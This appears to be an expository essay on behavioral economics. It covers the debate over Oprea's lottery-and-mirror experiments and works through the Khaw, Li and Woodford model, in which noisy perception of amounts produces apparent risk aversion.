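Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Before the tasks, participants answered practice questions about how lotteries and mirrors paid, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of mirrors was close to the expected reward, while the median valuation of lotteries still followed prospect theory. Simonsohn summarises the critique on the blog Data Colada and argues that careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern.

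A simple example shows how. Suppose the sure amounts on the list run from $0 to $25, one person in five switches at a random point, and everyone else values the mirrors exactly. Random switches average $12.50, so the group's mean valuation of the 10% mirror is

0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50

and its mean for the 90% mirror is $20.50. With a straight value function, these means imply weights of 0.18 and 0.82. The first is almost the same as the 0.186 that the 1992 curve gives to a 10% chance of a gain, although nobody in the group has a weighting curve. Blavatskyy's theory of errors that stay within a gamble's best and worst outcomes relies on the same effect.

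The median in this example is exactly right because most people's answers are. Medians are therefore useful when a minority answers carelessly, but they can also hide what a large minority does.

Oprea (2025) reports in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that, among people with no practice errors, mean valuations of mirrors still departed from expected reward in the direction of prospect theory in every task that tested the fourfold pattern or loss aversion (p < 0.001 in each). The correlation between lotteries and mirrors was about as strong in this group as in the full sample. About three quarters of the deviations in mirrors were in the direction that prospect theory predicts.

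None of this rules out carelessness. On a list from $0 to $25, someone who switches at random would overvalue the 10% mirror 90% of the time and the 25% mirror 75% of the time, because most of the list lies above the correct answer. Lottery and mirror valuations would also be correlated if some people answered both carelessly.

Oprea has a stronger case against the idea that people mistook mirrors for lotteries. One practice question described 50 boxes with $16 and 50 empty ones, and asked for the chance of receiving $8. The answer is 100% for the mirror and 0% for the lottery. Participants had to correct each mistake before continuing, and the error rate on mirror questions that could reveal this confusion fell by more than half from the first question to the last. People who made more practice errors also showed a stronger prospect-theory pattern in both mirrors and lotteries. Merely mistaking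 mirrors for lotteries should not have affected their lottery valuations.

Low effort therefore seems a better explanation than a lasting misunderstanding of the payments. Oprea regards low effort as part of how people respond to complexity, while Simonsohn regards it as measurement error. They agree that such errors can look like probability weighting and that earlier researchers paid too little attention to them. They mainly disagree about whether Oprea's participants were typical.

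According to Data Colada, 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among participants who made no practice errors, the rate was 12.4%, higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies.

The experiment shows that rough or careless valuation can produce the patterns of CPT without risk. It doesn't establish that such valuation causes most of the pattern in lotteries, because many of the people who made no practice errors valued mirrors correctly but still distorted the values of lotteries.

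Random answers can't create a majority for the worse of two options, so carelessness can't explain why 84% of people chose the stable tower in the cup survey. But carelessness could distort parameters estimated from average valuations.

Two later experiments on choices between two options had conflicting results. Oprea cites a 2023 study by Vieider in which people chose almost identically among lotteries and among mirrors. Data Colada reports a newer experiment by Wu, one of the critics, that found large differences. People in Wu's experiment took more risk with lotteries when a gain was unlikely than when it was likely, as CPT predicts, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Wu's results don't fit prospect theory perfectly, since only half of the participants took the lottery with a 10% chance of winning. Until someone explains why the two studies differ, it is unclear how much of the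 distortion in simple choices depends on risk.

### When the noise comes before the valuation

The mirror experiments suggest that bias and noise may have a common source. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) develops a theory of this kind, in which people want the highest expected reward but have only a rough sense of how large each amount is. They can read and repeat the numbers correctly, but they make errors when they judge the amounts by feel, much as people do when they estimate the number of dots on a screen without counting.

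Consider a choice between a sure amount C and a chance p of a prize X. The person's impressions of the two amounts are

r_X = ln X + error

r_C = ln C + error

where the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation ν. The logarithm means that the errors are proportional to the amounts, so $10 and $11 are as hard to tell apart as $100 and $110.

The person also has an idea of what amounts are typical. Suppose they expect the logarithm of either amount to be normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An unusually high impression is then more likely to contain a positive error than a negative one, so the best estimate lies between the impression and the typical amount. By Bayes' rule, the estimates are

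E[X | r_X] = A × exp(β × r_X)

E[C | r_C] = A × exp(β × r_C)

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

The constant A is the same in both cases. With no noise, β is 1 and the person makes no correction. As the noise grows, β falls towards 0 and the estimates depend more on what the person expected.

The person takes the gamble if p × E[X | r_X] is greater than E[C | r_C]. Taking logarithms gives

r_X − r_C > ln(1/p) / β

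The difference between the impressions is normally distributed around ln(X/C) with standard deviation √2 × ν, so

P(gamble) = Φ((ln(X/C) − ln(1/p)/β) / (√2 × ν))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person gambles half the time when X/C = (1/p)^(1/β). If β is below 1, this prize is larger than the fair one, which is C/p. The person therefore appears risk-averse, even though the model contains no dislike of risk.

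For example, suppose a person chooses between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130, with σ = 0.3 and ν = 0.2, which makes β about 0.69. If the person's impressions are accurate, the prize feels 30% larger than the sure amount. The person corrects for likely error and estimates that the prize is only about 1.20 times as large (1.3^0.69). That estimate would have to be at least 1.25 to make up for the 20% chance of getting nothing, so the person takes the $100.

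The table shows how often the person in the example gambles at different levels of perceptual noise:

| Noise ν | β | Share who gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 21% |

Softmax noise enters after the person has valued the options, so it could only lower the share choosing the option with the higher expected reward towards 50%. In the perceptual model, more noise also leads to a stronger correction, which can lower the share below 50% without a separate parameter for risk.

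The same correction makes people seek risk when they face losses. If the choice is between a certain loss of $100 and an 80% chance of losing $130, the person again underestimates how much larger $130 is than $100. At ν = 0.2, they take the gamble 58% of the time.

This version doesn't explain why people like long shots. It assumes they know the probability exactly, so it predicts risk aversion for every gain. With β = 0.69, it predicts that a person would value a 5% chance of $100 at only about $1.30, whereas the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued it at $14.

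Adding noise to the perception of probability can reverse this. For example, a person correcting for that noise might move the log-odds of a 5% chance 40% of the way toward even odds, and so treat it as about 15%. They would do the same with a mirror in which 5% of the boxes contain money, so this theory predicts similar distortions with and without risk. In a later experiment, reported in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford asked people how much they would pay for lotteries. The size of the stakes affected both how far bids were from the expected reward and whether they were above or below it. The researchers account for these departures with a model in which people adapt their bids to cognitive noise.

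### Testing the perceptual model

In the 2021 study, 20 Columbia University students each made several hundred choices between a sure amount of money and a 58% chance of a prize. The sure amounts ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and each prize was one to four times the sure amount. Khaw and colleagues avoided round numbers to discourage exact calculation, and repeated each question several times in random order.

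The model predicts that only the ratio X/C matters, so doubling both amounts should leave choices unchanged. To test this, the researchers compared one curve for all the sure amounts with a separate curve for each. The single curve had the better BIC, both for the pooled data and when they fitted each person separately. The prediction was not exactly right, because choices responded less strongly to the size of the prize when the sure amount was $31.40.

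They then compared their model with an expected utility model that uses a power function for the utility of money and adds noise after valuation. All three models in the table have two parameters. The scores are log-likelihoods on held-out quarters of the data.

| Model | Same parameters for everyone | Separate parameters for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy perception | −940.0 | −677.5 |
| Expected utility with softmax | −993.5 | −688.0 |
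| Expected utility with normal noise | −1,001.8 | −763.2 |

The perceptual model did best in both comparisons, although its lead over softmax was much smaller when each person had separate parameters. Adding probability weighting to the expected-utility models didn't improve them enough to justify the extra parameter.

This is good evidence against noise of a constant size in utility, but it doesn't show that noise comes before valuation. The ratio rule from Stott's comparison also makes choices depend only on X/C. With power utility, its log-odds of gambling are

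θ × (α × ln(X/C) − ln(1/p))

If α equals β, this is proportional to the expression inside Φ in the perceptual model. The two models can then make nearly identical predictions, differing only in whether the noise is logistic or normal. In one model people have curved utility and make errors after valuation, and in the other they misjudge the amounts and correct for it. Collecting more choices of this kind would not distinguish the two models.

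The perceptual model's predictions also depend heavily on the amounts people expect. Khaw and colleagues assumed that people correct prizes and sure amounts towards the same typical value. But prizes in their experiment ranged from one to four times the sure amount, so a typical prize was about twice as large. Suppose a participant learned this and corrected each amount towards its own typical value. With β = 0.69 and the same σ for both amounts, they would gamble half the time at a prize of about 1.61 times the sure amount. The fair ratio is 1/0.58, or 1.72, so they would look slightly risk-seeking. The model predicts risk aversion here only if people keep using general expectations that don't fit the experiment.

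### Telling misperception from dislike of risk

Measuring noise independently of the gambles is one way to separate the explanations. If misperception causes risk aversion, people who are worse at judging quantities should require a larger premium to gamble. Curved utility gives no reason to expect this. Khaw and colleagues found that people whose choices were more random also tended to be more risk-averse. They report that a 2018 replication by Garcia and colleagues found the same, and that both tendencies were correlated with a separate measure of how imprecisely people represent numbers. The separate measure matters because estimating noise and risk aversion from the same choices can create a correlation between them.

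This supports the perceptual model only indirectly, since people who are good with numbers may differ in other ways. A stronger test would change the noise for the same person. Khaw and colleagues cite a study in which people appeared more risk-averse when they had to keep other information in mind. Such a test is most useful on questions where the person usually gambles. If distraction only adds noise after valuation, the share of gambles should fall towards 50%. If it makes the amounts harder to judge, the share can fall below 50%, as it does in the table above.

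Changing the range of amounts would also help distinguish the two explanations. If people adjust their judgements of amounts towards what they expect, seeing a long series of larger prizes first should change how they answer the same question, whereas a fixed utility curve predicts no change.

Researchers could also show people the expected reward of each option. Khaw and colleagues don't expect anyone to choose a sure $20 over a sure $22, because people can compare two stated amounts exactly. In their model, someone who sees that the gamble is worth $104 on average should therefore choose it over a sure $100. But Oprea cites several studies that found little evidence that showing expected rewards changes how people value lotteries. This is a serious problem for the idea that people want the highest expected reward and only misjudge it. The objection is weaker against Oprea's own explanation,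 because people may still find it hard to work out how much risk they will accept.

Mirrors provide another test if the same person makes repeated choices about both mirrors and lotteries. In Khaw and colleagues' model, a person who estimates a mirror's value intuitively does so the same way as for the lottery, so the choices should be the same. Wu's results count against this prediction, and Vieider's support it.

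Any difference between the two sets of choices could then help measure the effect of risk. Suppose someone values the 90% lottery of $25 at $18 and its mirror at $20. The lottery valuation is $4.50 below the expected reward of $22.50, but the valuation of the riskless mirror is also $2.50 below it. In this comparison, a dislike of risk can explain at most the remaining $2, and some of that may still be error. Oprea cites experiments by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues in which people made more mistakes in risky versions of a problem than in equivalent ones without risk.
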